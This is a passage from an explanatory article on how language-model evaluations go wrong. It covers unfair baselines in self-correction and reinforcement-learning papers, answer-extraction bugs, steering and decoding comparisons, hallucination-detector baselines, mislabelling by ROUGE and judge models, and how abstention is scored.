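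The evaluation without labels also has a weakness, because the review prompt for GPT-3.5 included the words "find problems with your answer", which suggest that there are some. This may be why its CommonSenseQA score fell by nearly half. Huang and colleagues tried three prompts with more neutral wording on GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2, and none of them improved accuracy. With the best one, GPT-4 Turbo went from 91.5% to 91.0% on 200 GSM8K questions, a difference of one question. Llama 2 fell from 62.0% to between 30.5% and 41.5% after two rounds, depending on the prompt. The harm from self-correction without outside information therefore depended a lot on the model and the wording.

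### A vote of three and a missing instruction

The second fault was an unequal number of samples. Du and colleagues tested debate on 100 GSM8K questions and compared it with a vote over three answers. Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on all 1,319 questions. In their debate, three copies of GPT-3.5 each gave an answer and revised it twice, for a total of nine responses. Debate scored 83.0% and a vote over three independent answers scored 82.5%, but a vote over nine, the same number debate used, scored 88.2%, which is 5.2 points higher than debate.

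The third fault, a weak first prompt, affected Self-Refine, another self-correction method. One of its tests was CommonGen-Hard, where the model has to write coherent text using 20 to 30 given concepts and is scored on the share it includes. The original first prompt didn't clearly require the text to include all of them. That requirement became clear only during self-correction, when the feedback step had the model identify the missing concepts.

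Huang and colleagues added a sentence to the first prompt asking for a paragraph with all of the concepts. The results with GPT-3.5, in per cent:

| First prompt | First text | After self-correction | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 53.0 | 61.1 | +8.1 |
| With the requirement spelled out | 81.8 | 75.1 | −6.7 |

The extra sentence raised the score by 28.8 points, more than three times the gain from self-correction, and took one model call instead of seven. The new prompt also asks for a paragraph, which may have helped because a longer text has room for more concepts. Both rows used the same self-correction prompts, so whether self-correction raised or lowered the score depended entirely on how well the first prompt described the task.

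Huang and colleagues object to oracle labels because a user who already has the right answer doesn't need to ask the model. They don't object to outside feedback that can be available to users, such as a program's error messages or web search results, which can help a model find its mistakes.

### Self-correction in reasoning models

All of these models date from 2023, so the results are weak evidence about current reasoning models. Developers now train models with reinforcement learning on checkable answers, and these models often go back over their own steps before they answer. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that words signaling self-reflection became more frequent on test questions as training went on. This change in the model's wording doesn't show how often it corrected a real mistake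 or abandoned a right answer.

Training of this kind uses correct answers, but that isn't the oracle fault as long as the model has no access to the test answers. A newer model may therefore have learned to do what GPT-3.5 could not. The results from the isolated copies in Bertalanič and Fortuna's control experiment suggest that revision can at least be part of a successful procedure, though an unknown part of their gain comes from the final vote.

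Evaluations of a separate review step for a reasoning model should test whether the review adds anything to the checking the model already does. The baseline should be the same model with its thinking budget increased by the number of tokens the review uses. Comparing a first answer with a revised one, as Huang and colleagues did, would no longer be enough, because the model may have corrected itself several times before giving its first answer.

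### Seven reinforcement-learning papers

In spring 2025, several papers reported that very little information was enough to train a model to reason better. One used a single maths problem, others rewarded the model for its own confidence, and one gave rewards at random. *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, 2025) reviews seven of the most popular of these papers. It compares each paper's scores for the model before training with the developer's official scores and with those that Hochlehnert and colleagues measured under a single set-up.

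In most of the papers, the starting scores were well below these reference scores. In quite a few, the model's score after training was still below its reference score from before training. Chandak and colleagues suspected that the causes were wrong answer formats, poor parsing, unsuitable temperatures and short output limits. If so, the training may mostly have adapted the models to the evaluation, and a better prompt or script could have achieved the same without training.

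*Spurious Rewards* is their first case. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with five kinds of reward and tested it on MATH-500. They started from a score of 49.4%, while Hochlehnert and colleagues had measured 64.3% for the same untrained model:

| Reward for | Score after training (%) | Gain over 49.4 | Gain over 64.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 78.5 | 29.1 | 14.2 |
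| Agreement with the model's own majority answer | 76.5 | 27.1 | 12.2 |
| Particular wrong answers | 73.5 | 24.1 | 9.2 |
| Nothing (assigned at random) | 70.8 | 21.4 | 6.5 |
| Putting any answer in the marked box | 63.2 | 13.8 | −1.1 |

With the higher starting score, the gain from random rewards falls from about 21 points to about 6, the gain from the box disappears, and the gain from correct answers halves. Random rewards originally achieved 74% of the gain from correct ones, but on the new baseline they achieve only 46%. The low baseline therefore inflated every gain and made useless rewards look nearly as good as useful ones.

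### The objection that nobody re-ran the models

The last column subtracts one laboratory's score from another's. Critics pointed out that Chandak and colleagues had compared published numbers without running the models themselves. Hochlehnert and colleagues' set-up may give every model higher scores. If it also added 15 points to the trained model's score, the gain would still be 21 points. Prabhu is an author of both studies, so the comparison isn't independent of Hochlehnert and colleagues' work, but two other research groups had measured 63.6% and 64.8% for the same untrained model.

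The critics also noted that the developer's report gives 55.4% for this model with four worked examples, which makes 49% believable. Chandak and colleagues replied that the 55.4% is for the full MATH test set and can't be compared with MATH-500. That reply is weak because MATH-500 is a random sample of the full test set, so the choice of questions should change the score by only about 2 points. The gap between 55.4% and 64.3% is about four times that, and differences in how people ran the test are a much more likely explanation.

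When asked about a re-run, they said that to their knowledge none of the papers had released checkpoints, the saved parameters of the trained models. They accepted a milder reading of their critique, that the papers provide too little evidence for their conclusions but may still be right. This reading is sensible because a suspiciously low baseline is a reason to repeat an experiment but doesn't by itself establish what the repeat would find.

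### Placeholder text as a prompt

The authors of *Spurious Rewards* had partly done the missing experiment. They tested the same untrained model on MATH-500 with five prompts. The last column below divides the accuracy by the share of responses in which the script could find an answer:

| Prompt | Accuracy (%) | Responses with a readable answer (%) | Accuracy among those (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's default | 49.4 | 78.9 | 63 |
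| "Math Problem:" before the question | 55.8 | 72.1 | 77 |
| The prompt from SimpleRL-Zoo, a training method | 63.2 | 85.4 | 74 |
| Hochlehnert and colleagues' prompt | 61.6 | 93.1 | 66 |
| A paragraph of Latin placeholder text | 68.8 | 84.1 | 82 |

Replacing the default prompt with meaningless placeholder text raised the score by 19.4 points, almost as much as the reported gain from 300 steps of training with random rewards. Some of the differences between prompts come from format, since the script couldn't find an answer in a fifth of the responses to the default prompt. But format can't explain all of them, because the default prompt would have scored only 63% even if those responses had been right as often as the rest. The prompts also changed how well the model solved the problems, or at least how often it reached the end of a solution.

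In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post to *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues attribute the different baseline scores in the literature to this sensitivity and say that their results are robust across prompts. That describes the final scores better than the gains. When they trained and tested the model with each of three prompts (the default, "Math Problem:" and SimpleRL-Zoo's), the final scores were similar, so the gain from a baseline of 63.2% must be about 14 points smaller than the gain from 49.4%. The critics of the re-reading were right that a better set-up could have raised the scores both before and after training, but in this case it seems to have raised mainly the score before training.

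Shao and colleagues used the developer's default prompt, which happened to work poorly for this model. Many people would consider that prompt the fairest choice, so the low baseline wasn't obviously meant to mislead.

Chat models are trained with a template, a fixed set of markers around each message. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models did worse without their template, although base models may do better without one. A paper that omits the template for both models it compares can therefore put an instruction-tuned baseline at a disadvantage. Qwen2.5-Math's template also inserts a default instruction if the experimenter doesn't supply one, so two groups that both believe they gave no instruction may have sent the model different text.

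### What random rewards did to the model

Shao and colleagues attribute the remaining gain to a habit that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had before the training. It wrote Python code in 65% of its responses, although it couldn't run the code and had to predict the output. Its accuracy was 60.9% with code and 28.0% without it. After training with random rewards, it wrote code in more than 90% of its responses.

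The training algorithm, GRPO, has the model write several answers to each problem and makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely. If the rewards are random, these changes should cancel out on average. But GRPO clips each update, which limits how far a token's probability can move. Shao and colleagues calculate that clipping slightly favours what the model already tends to write. When they turned clipping off, random rewards no longer reliably raised the score.

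A prompt can produce the same habit. When the researchers made every response start with "Let's solve this using Python", the untrained model scored 64.4%, a gain of 15 points with no training. The same opening reduced Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%, so it's a strong baseline only for models that are already good at predicting the output of code. (Contamination may also have contributed to Qwen's gains, as Wu and colleagues argue.)

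Shao and colleagues warned researchers in the first version of the paper to test new rewards on models other than Qwen. In the revised abstract of February 2026, they write that gains from random rewards on Qwen "do not reflect genuine capability improvements", which is close to what Chandak and colleagues had argued. The abstract still reports the 21.4-point gain, though, and a reader who sees only that number will overestimate how much random rewards can do.

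### One training example and a stronger baseline

Wang and colleagues' paper on training with a single example shows a better way to respond to such criticism. They raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 36.0% to 73.6% on MATH-500 by training it on one maths problem. The October 2025 version includes an additional baseline, "for a fairer comparison", in which the same model is trained with a reward for any answer that the script can read, right or wrong.

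According to the abstract, 8.6 points of the 37.6-point improvement go beyond format correction. The format baseline must therefore have reached about 65.0%, a gain of 29 points. The average across six maths benchmarks rose by 18.1 points, from 17.6% to 35.7%, and 7.0 of those points go beyond format correction.

In another run, which trained the same model on a problem about the wind pressure on a sail, the model learned to finish its solution to a test problem but still couldn't solve it. The problem asked for the roots of a cubic equation. Before training, the model copied the problem and then repeated the word "Highlight" without giving an answer. After 500 training steps, it worked through the algebra and gave a boxed answer of 5, but the correct answer was 3, 5 and 7.

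The name "format correction" may understate what this baseline does. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, rewarding any boxed answer also made the larger Qwen model write more code. The 8.6 points are best understood as the benefit of rewarding the right answer to that one problem rather than any readable answer. This is much less than 37.6 points, but it's a fairly large gain over a demanding baseline.

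Some gains from reinforcement learning remain even with better baselines. In the re-test by Hochlehnert and colleagues, Open Reasoner Zero raised the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B from 64.6% to 83.9% on MATH-500. Unlike Oat-Zero, it also beat the developer's instruction-tuned version of its starting model, which scored 77.1%.

### When the script reads the wrong number

Answer extraction can also create a false result about prompting. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of getting a model to reason step by step. Few-shot prompting puts worked examples before the question, as Wei and colleagues did in 2022. Zero-shot prompting gives only an instruction to reason step by step and put the final answer in a marked box.

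Two popular evaluation programs, OpenCompass and Open-Instruct, typically score GSM8K by taking the last number in the response. If a model gives 24 as its boxed answer and then adds that this is the cost of 12 gift bags, the script extracts 12 and marks the answer wrong. Few-shot prompting is less affected because worked examples that end with the answer teach the model to stop there. Its higher scores can then look like better reasoning when the examples have only made the answer easier to extract.

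Cheng and colleagues changed the scoring script to read the boxed answer. Zero-shot accuracy rose substantially, above that of every few-shot variant. This first comparison was uneven because they corrected the scoring only for zero-shot. In later experiments, they used the corrected script for every prompt. On most of the newer models, prompts with eight worked examples then did about as well as prompts with none, or slightly worse, whichever of several methods was used to select the examples.

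Another experiment supports this explanation. Using the old script, the researchers replaced parts of the worked examples with "xxx". Removing the questions lowered accuracy somewhat and removing the reasoning lowered it more, but keeping just the closing phrase "So the answer is" still helped. When they blanked out that phrase too, accuracy fell to the zero-shot level.

Older or weaker models, such as Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.2 1B, still benefited clearly from worked examples after the correction, so the finding doesn't overturn the original work on chain-of-thought prompting. A strong recent model was probably trained on so many worked solutions that eight more in the prompt add little. A new method for choosing worked examples therefore needs corrected zero-shot prompting as a baseline, which may be harder to beat on a strong model than an older selection method.

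Two prompts can get the same score while the model fails different questions under each. Llama 3.1 8B made almost the same number of errors on GSM8K with and without examples. It failed 91 questions under both prompts, 92 only without examples and 91 only with them. With 183 questions changing between right and wrong, a net difference is significant in the paired test only if it reaches 27 questions, or 2 points. A paper that reports a 1-point gain from better examples on such a model therefore has very little evidence that the examples helped, even if its script extracts every answer correctly.

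### Signs that a reader can check

The quickest check is to look up the baseline model's score elsewhere. If the developer or an independent evaluation reports a much higher score on the same questions, the paper's baseline is suspect, especially if the higher score also beats the proposed method. Random variation is unlikely to explain such a gap on MATH-500 for a model like Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose scores had a spread of only 0.5 points across runs in Hochlehnert and colleagues' tests. For the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter version, the spread was 5.5 points, so a gap of a few points could be due to chance.

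A published score has to be for the same model and test setup to serve as a baseline. Developers often advertise the instruction-tuned version of a model, and some official scores include worked examples or a vote over several answers. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that comparing a zero-shot score after training with the developer's few-shot score isn't fully fair. They argue that a method which claims to improve reasoning should at least beat a few worked examples, since these take almost no effort to add. That standard is reasonable for a claim about new abilities, but too strict for a paper that only asks which of two rewards works better under the same prompt.

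Missing settings are another warning sign. A reader needs the full prompt for both sides, the chat template, the temperature, the output limit and the rule for extracting answers. Hochlehnert and colleagues listed the settings that the developers of 21 reasoning models had used on a maths contest. Temperatures ranged from 0 to 0.7 and output limits from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens, and several entries were blank because the information wasn't available. A baseline score copied from a paper with a 3,000-token limit can't be compared with the score of a new method whose limit is ten times as high. Reporting the percentage of responses that hit the limit and the percentage that contained no readable answer would expose many of these faults.

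Tuning only the proposed method is harder to spot, because papers rarely report how many versions the authors tried. If someone tries 20 equally good prompts whose scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best will score about 1.9 points above their average. An equally good baseline that got one attempt will appear to lose by about that much. If a paper says "we found this prompt to work best" about its method, it should also describe a similar search for the baseline's prompt.

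It helps to check everywhere a procedure uses the reference answers, which should be used only for final scoring. If they are also used to decide when the model stops revising, which of several attempts counts, or which questions get a second try, the method relies on information that its users won't have. Huang and colleagues complain that some papers mention this only in less prominent sections, so reading the abstract and the main results table is not enough to rule it out.

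## What factuality methods must be compared with

Factuality methods work in such different ways that no single baseline suits them all. For each kind, though, there is a cheap procedure that might do the same job:

| Method | Simple rival | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Steering or changed decoding | An instruction or a few examples in the prompt, and a greedy pass | These change the same model's answers without touching its internals |
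| Retrieval with a new component | The same documents without the component | The documents may account for the whole gain |
| Self-checking | More samples at equal cost | Extra attempts may help as much as checking |
| Hallucination detector | Answer length, token probability, or asking the model directly | Each is cheap and may carry the same signal |
| Any method that makes the model decline more often | The baseline with a confidence threshold | A model makes fewer errors if it answers fewer questions |

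### Steering against a prompt

Anyone who can change a model's activations can also change its prompt, so a steering method should do something that a sentence of instructions can't. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, ran this comparison with two of Google's Gemma 2 models. The task was to work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into answers to ordinary instructions. A judge model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer that fails on any of them scores zero. Some of the averages:

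| Way of controlling the model | Score (0–2) |
|---|---|
| Prompt written by another language model | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a trained steering method introduced in the paper | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 |

The fourth row shows the simple kind of steering that many truthfulness papers build on. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks activations into thousands of features, which a researcher can turn up or down. Wu and colleagues even gave the steering methods a tuning advantage. They tried 14 steering strengths for each concept and used half of the instructions to pick the best one, while the prompt got a single attempt.

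Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that this underestimated sparse autoencoders. They chose features by matching them to the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts, and tuned the steering strength separately for each feature. On several of the forums, steering did about as well as LoRA, though still worse than prompting. Scores for prompting also rose, possibly because the new concepts were simpler, so an easier task may explain part of the improvement.

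They also suggest that a prompt can seem an unfair baseline, since developers train models to follow prompts. That objection is reasonable if the question is whether a feature represents a concept. It doesn't apply to a paper that recommends steering to reduce false statements, because its readers can all write a prompt.

Steering can sometimes beat prompting. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) describes a steering method that imitates what a prompt does to the model's activations, with a strength that varies from token to token. It compares favourably with prompting on the AxBench task, but prompting does better on IFEval, which has more complex instructions.

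AxBench tests concepts, not facts, and its result may not carry over to factuality. A prompt can easily ask for text about the Golden Gate Bridge, but asking a model to be truthful gives it no new knowledge. Steering therefore needs to be compared with prompting on factual questions, and papers often omit this comparison. The truthfulness experiment in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) compares its method only with no steering and one other steering method. It also uses only 81 TruthfulQA questions, some of which are used to compute the steering direction. If half are left for the test, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 8 percentage points. *TRACESTEER* (2026), which steers models that fill in a text over several passes, does include a suitable baseline, a prompt with worked examples, to test "whether contextual examples alone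 can improve factual generation".

### Decoding methods outside their first benchmark

DoLa is a decoding method that favours tokens whose probability rises between an earlier layer and the last one. *DoLa* (2023) reports that the method lengthens decoding time by only 1 to 8%. The original gains were mostly on first-generation Llama models, with a smaller check on one other model.

Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, repeated the test on ten models from seven families. They used multiple-choice TruthfulQA and FACTOR, where the model has to prefer the true continuation of a news passage to false ones. Both the baseline and DoLa had six examples in the prompt. Some of the results, in per cent:

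| Model | TruthfulQA (MC1), baseline | With DoLa | FACTOR, baseline | With DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 26 | 32 | 58 | 63 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 23 | 26 | 51 | 48 |
| Llama 2 7B | 29 | 29 | 72 | 73 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 32 | 76 | 76 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 32 | 76 | 76 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 44 | 39 | 82 | 82 |

These are DoLa's scores with the best settings for each model, chosen by the same measure that the table reports. That choice should have favored DoLa, but Llama 1 was the only model it improved on both benchmarks.

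Da Silva and colleagues also found a scoring mistake in the original DoLa evaluation. DoLa gives each token the logarithm of a ratio between two probabilities, and a script must convert these numbers back into probabilities before adding them up over an answer. The original script skipped the conversion, so an answer's length alone could raise or lower its score. On Llama 1 7B, the reported MC2 score rose from 41% to 64%, but with the correct calculation it rises only to 52%, so about half of the gain came from the mistake.

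Their explanation for the missing gains is that the probabilities of right and wrong answers start to rise at the same layer, so comparing layers does little to tell them apart. They tested only multiple-choice formats, and DoLa might do better when models write their own answers.

### Contrastive decoding against greedy decoding

The case against contrastive decoding is stronger, though it comes from models that describe images. These methods run the model twice, the second time on an input meant to provoke hallucinations, such as a blurred image $v^*$ in place of the real image $v$. They then subtract:

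$$z_{\text{new}} = (1+\alpha)\,z(v) - \alpha\,z(v^*)$$

where $z$ is the score of a candidate token and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Tokens that the model favours even without a clear image should lose out. A second rule, the plausibility constraint, discards any token whose probability is below some fraction of the top token's, commonly a tenth.

Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, separated the two parts. The table gives the percentage of captions that mention an object not in the image, for 500 images:

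| Decoding | LLaVA-1.5 7B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | InternVL3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| Contrast with a noisy image | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| Contrast with the least useful parts of the image | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Sampling with the plausibility constraint only | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Greedy decoding scores highest throughout. Some of its leads could be due to chance, since each score has a standard error of about 2 points, but even a tie would count against methods that need extra computation at every step. Contrastive methods can beat plain sampling because their plausibility constraint removes unlikely tokens, which pushes sampling towards the greedy answer.

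Bendre and colleagues then replaced the subtraction with random noise of similar size. On LLaVA, the noise scored 51.4%, compared with 57.2% for the noisy-image method, and 51.5%, compared with 51.8% for the other method. On POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in an image, they added the same constant to the "yes" score on every question. The best constant reached 86.9%, above greedy decoding (85.5%) and all three contrastive methods they tried. They picked the constant on the test questions, which slightly inflates its score, but the constant contains no information about any image. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) had already reported comparable POPE scores from sham methods unrelated to hallucination.

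A paper on text models that reports a gain over sampling should therefore include greedy decoding too. It costs nothing extra.

### Retrieval and self-checking

A retrieval system combines documents with whatever the paper adds, such as a step that reorders passages or checks the answer against them. To isolate the effect of the added component, the baseline should give the model the same passages and the same amount of room for them in its prompt. Suppose a model answers 50% of questions correctly unaided, 68% with the documents pasted into its prompt, and 70% with the full system. The documents account for 18 of the 20 points gained, and the new component for two. If the new component is a better way of finding passages, a fair comparison keeps the document collection and the number of passages the same and changes only the search method.

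Comparisons between different kinds of method need the same care. *TRACESTEER* compares its steering method with OSCAR, which rewrites the parts of an answer where the model appears uncertain and, in its original form, also looks up evidence. The lookup gives OSCAR information that a steering method lacks, but removing it changes the method OSCAR's developers proposed. Researchers can test both versions and state which claims each comparison supports.

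Self-checking, like debate, should be compared with repeated sampling that uses the same amount of compute. Factual answers are often whole sentences, so the baseline can group the sampled answers by meaning and return one from the largest group.

### What a hallucination detector has to beat

Some detectors need ten answers to the same question or access to the model's activations. The obvious rivals use much less. Length needs only the answer itself. Perplexity comes from the probabilities $p_t$ that the model gave to the $n$ tokens it wrote:

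$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_t\right)$$

A high value means that the model assigned low probability to its own words. The third baseline is to show the model the question and the answer and ask whether the answer is correct.

Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, ran the first two. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B answered about 11,600 questions from three datasets, and GPT-4o-mini judged the answers against the references. These are the average AUCs, where 0.5 is chance, with five worked examples in the prompt:

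| Detector | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of one answer | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Semantic entropy (how far ten answers differ in meaning) | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| EigenScore (how far the model's activations differ between answers) | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length of ten answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Spread of the ten lengths | 0.751 | 0.610 |

Wrong answers tended to be longer. Janiak and colleagues conclude that answer length often performs as well as or better than sophisticated detectors. This is true of EigenScore, whose correlation with answer length was 0.83 on Llama and 0.89 on Mistral, so it may mostly measure length. But the best detector still beat every length measure on both models. The best length measure also differed between the models, so someone who had to pick one in advance would have done worse.

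Perplexity slightly outperformed semantic entropy on Llama, even though semantic entropy requires sampling ten extra answers, but perplexity was far behind on Mistral. If a paper tested only one of these models, its conclusion about whether sampling is worth the extra computation could depend on which one it used.

The study did not include asking a language model directly as a baseline. AxBench did, but for a different task, detecting whether a text contains a concept. Asking a language model scored 0.929, close to the best method's 0.942. A classifier that only counts words scored 0.914, well above sparse autoencoders at 0.695. Wu and colleagues attribute the word-counting classifier's success to statistical quirks in the texts, which a language model had written.

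Hallucination benchmarks such as HaluEval also contain answers written by a model, so word counts and length are good checks there too. Length alone may not be enough. On MedHallu, Namjoo and colleagues got an AUC of 0.710 using the number of words and 0.821 using all six of their wording features together, so a detector that scores 0.8 would beat the length baseline but not the full set of wording features.

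### How the scorer can create a gain

To test a detector, researchers need to know which answers are false, and they usually use a program to label them because there are thousands. Many papers use ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap. It finds the longest sequence of words that the answer and the reference share in the same order, and computes what fraction of each text this sequence covers. The score is the harmonic mean of the two fractions. Answers that score below a threshold, often 0.3, count as hallucinated.

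Take a one-word reference, "Paris", and a correct answer of $n$ words that contains it. The shared sequence covers all of the reference and $1/n$ of the answer, so

$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2 \cdot 1 \cdot \frac{1}{n}}{1 + \frac{1}{n}} = \frac{2}{n+1}.$$

A five-word answer scores 0.33 and passes, but a six-word answer such as "The capital of France is Paris" scores 0.29, and the script labels it a hallucination.

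ROUGE labels inflate the scores of any detector that responds to length. For Mistral on one dataset, perplexity's AUC was 0.852 with ROUGE labels and 0.584 with GPT-4o-mini's. Janiak and colleagues call this a drop of 45.9%, but they divide the difference by the lower figure. Perplexity's margin above chance (an AUC of 0.5) fell by about three quarters. When they repeated the sentences of each answer, which adds no information, the AUC with ROUGE labels on that dataset rose from 0.852 to 0.964.

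Mistral's results fit the paper's conclusion of steep drops across all methods much better than Llama's do. On Llama, without worked examples in the prompt, three of the six detectors had a slightly or clearly higher average AUC with the judge's labels. Worked examples narrowed the gap for some detectors, probably because the examples made answers shorter and closer in form to the references.

To check the labels, three people rated 200 of Mistral's answers. GPT-4o-mini and ROUGE each caught 96% of the false answers, but only 40% of the answers ROUGE flagged were false, compared with 74% of those GPT-4o-mini flagged. The researchers deliberately included many answers on which the two disagreed, so ROUGE would do better on an ordinary sample.

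### What the judge counts as a hallucination

A model judge avoids the six-word problem but can make a subtler version of the same mistake. Suppose the question is who wrote *Hamlet*, the reference is "Shakespeare", and the model answers "Shakespeare, around 1600". Because the date is not in the reference, a judge will flag it if it checks for unsupported statements rather than false ones.

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, measured how much this matters. One person labelled 900 answers from three small models as factually correct or not, and a second person relabelled a third of them, with an agreement of 0.81 on a scale where 0 is chance. Seven judge models then labelled the answers twice, first with a prompt about support from the reference and then with one about factual correctness. Agreement with the human labels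 on the 300 answers written by Mistral 7B was:

| Judge | Support prompt | Correctness prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.02 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.19 | 0.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.28 | 0.22 |

With the support prompt, GPT-5.4 labelled 297 of the 300 answers as hallucinations, although the human had found only 153. Claude Opus 4.7 applied the same prompt more leniently. A stronger judge therefore does not protect against a badly chosen criterion. A longer version of the support prompt, tested on GPT-5-mini, brought no detectable improvement.

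The human used the same criterion as the second prompt, which gave that prompt a built-in advantage. The first prompt might be the right one for a summary of a supplied document, where added facts are a fault. Even so, when the researchers removed the extra material from answers, the rate of false alarms under the support prompt fell from 52.9% to 23.2%. A method that only makes a model's answers shorter could therefore appear to cut hallucinations sharply without correcting any errors.

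Older scorers did worse. ROUGE-L's agreement with the human labels was only 0.40 to 0.48, even with thresholds tuned on those labels. The best thresholds were between 0.03 and 0.07, while published detector papers use 0.3 or 0.5. A model trained to decide whether one text follows from another scored close to zero at its standard threshold, because it flagged nearly everything the short reference didn't contain.

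### Judges and deliberately altered answers

Another way to test a scorer is to add known amounts of error to correct answers. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 questions that people had typed into Google, with reference answers of a few sentences. A language model paraphrased each answer and then wrote four versions with progressively more altered facts. In one example, the first version moves the adoption of the Declaration of Independence from July 4 to August 5, and the last puts the colonies under Spanish rule. A good scorer should rank the five versions from least to most altered.

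Six open models, used as judges and given the reference, had rank correlations of 0.70 to 0.86 with the true order. (The paper reports these as negative numbers because scores should fall as errors increase.) Scorers that split the answer into separate claims and then check each one reached 0.94 to 0.96. Most of these comparisons change both the procedure and the model. Only Llama 3.3 70B was used in both procedures, reaching 0.86 as a judge and 0.94 when used to split the answer into claims, which is some evidence that the procedure itself helps.

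I would not conclude from this that claim-splitting is the better scorer in general. The test defines an answer's quality by how many of its facts have changed, which is close to what a claim-splitting scorer counts. A judge that gives the lowest mark to an answer with one fatal error would score poorly on this test, though a user might agree with it. The altered answers also contain no true additions, so the test can't detect the fault that Valjakka and colleagues found. The experiments come from a 2025 workshop paper, and the judges it used were already small or old at the time.

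### Scoring a refusal to answer

Evaluations also differ in how they score abstention, and the choice can determine which method scores best. TruthfulQA counts "No comment" as truthful, while Janiak and colleagues counted a refusal as a hallucination.

*SH2* (Kai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a decoding method that repeats the words of the question that the model found hardest to predict, and favours tokens that this repetition makes more likely. On Llama 2 7B, it raised the share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA from 48.6% to 64.4%, but the share that were both truthful and informative rose only from 40.8% to 42.2%. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from answers that were truthful but uninformative. On Llama 1, SH2 had the highest truthful score of the methods compared, but two other methods, whose scores Kai and colleagues copied from other papers, had a higher share of answers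 that were both truthful and informative. Instructing the model to answer only when certain might have had much the same effect as SH2, but the main comparison doesn't include this baseline.

In one example from the DoLa paper, the baseline declines to comment and gets a perfect score for truthfulness, while DoLa gives a detailed wrong answer.

Suppose system A answers all of 100 questions and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. System B gets 50 right and 20 wrong and abstains on 30. A has more right answers. B is right more often when it answers, 71% of the time against 60%. If a right answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing and a wrong answer costs $\lambda$ points, the scores are $60 - 40\lambda$ and $50 - 20\lambda$:

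| Cost of a wrong answer ($\lambda$) | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | 20 | 30 |
| 3 | −60 | −10 |

B scores higher when the penalty for a wrong answer is more than half the credit for a right one. In the last row, a system that never answered would score higher than both.

Most benchmarks use the first row. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this kind of grading teaches models to guess. With $\lambda = 0$, a guess that has any chance $p$ of being right is worth more than an abstention, so a developer who trains and selects models by such scores will end up with one that bluffs. They proposed that tests deduct points for errors and state the penalty in the instructions. A model that knows the penalty should answer when $p - (1-p)\lambda > 0$, which means when

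$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

With a penalty of 0.5, that is a one-in-three chance, and with a penalty of 3 it is three in four.

The argument about incentives is sound, but ordinary accuracy still matters when wrong answers are penalized. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) had pointed out some months earlier, in *HalluLens*, that abstaining prevents invented content without adding any knowledge. One of their tests covers only facts that the model should have seen in training, so an ideal model would never need to refuse. A method that makes a model more cautious can lower the score on this test while raising the score on questions about things that don't exist, and a paper that reports only one of these scores hides the tradeoff. There is also no single correct value of $\lambda$, because the right value depends on how much a wrong answer harms the user, which a benchmark designer can't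 know.

For comparing two methods, there is a way round this. Coverage is the share of questions a system answers. If both systems answer $n$ questions and one gets $R$ of them right, its score is

$$R - \lambda(n - R) = (1+\lambda)R - \lambda n,$$

which rises with $R$ whatever the penalty. At equal coverage, the system with more right answers wins for every $\lambda$, and nobody has to agree on a price for errors.

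To compare A with B, a paper should drop A's 30 least confident answers, measuring confidence by token probability or by agreement among several samples. If 20 of those 30 are wrong, A is left with 50 right and 20 wrong, the same result as B. Dropping 30 answers at random would remove 12 wrong ones on average, so the confidence measure has to be informative but can be far from perfect. If A's threshold removes more than 20 wrong answers, B is the worse system at that coverage, even though it looked more reliable in the original comparison. A paper that proposes B should report this baseline, with the threshold set on separate questions.

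## Designing an experiment that supports the claim

Most faults in a comparison are cheap to avoid before the experiment and expensive to repair afterwards. A team that picks its baselines after seeing the results will also be tempted to stop at the ones its method beats. A safer order of work is:

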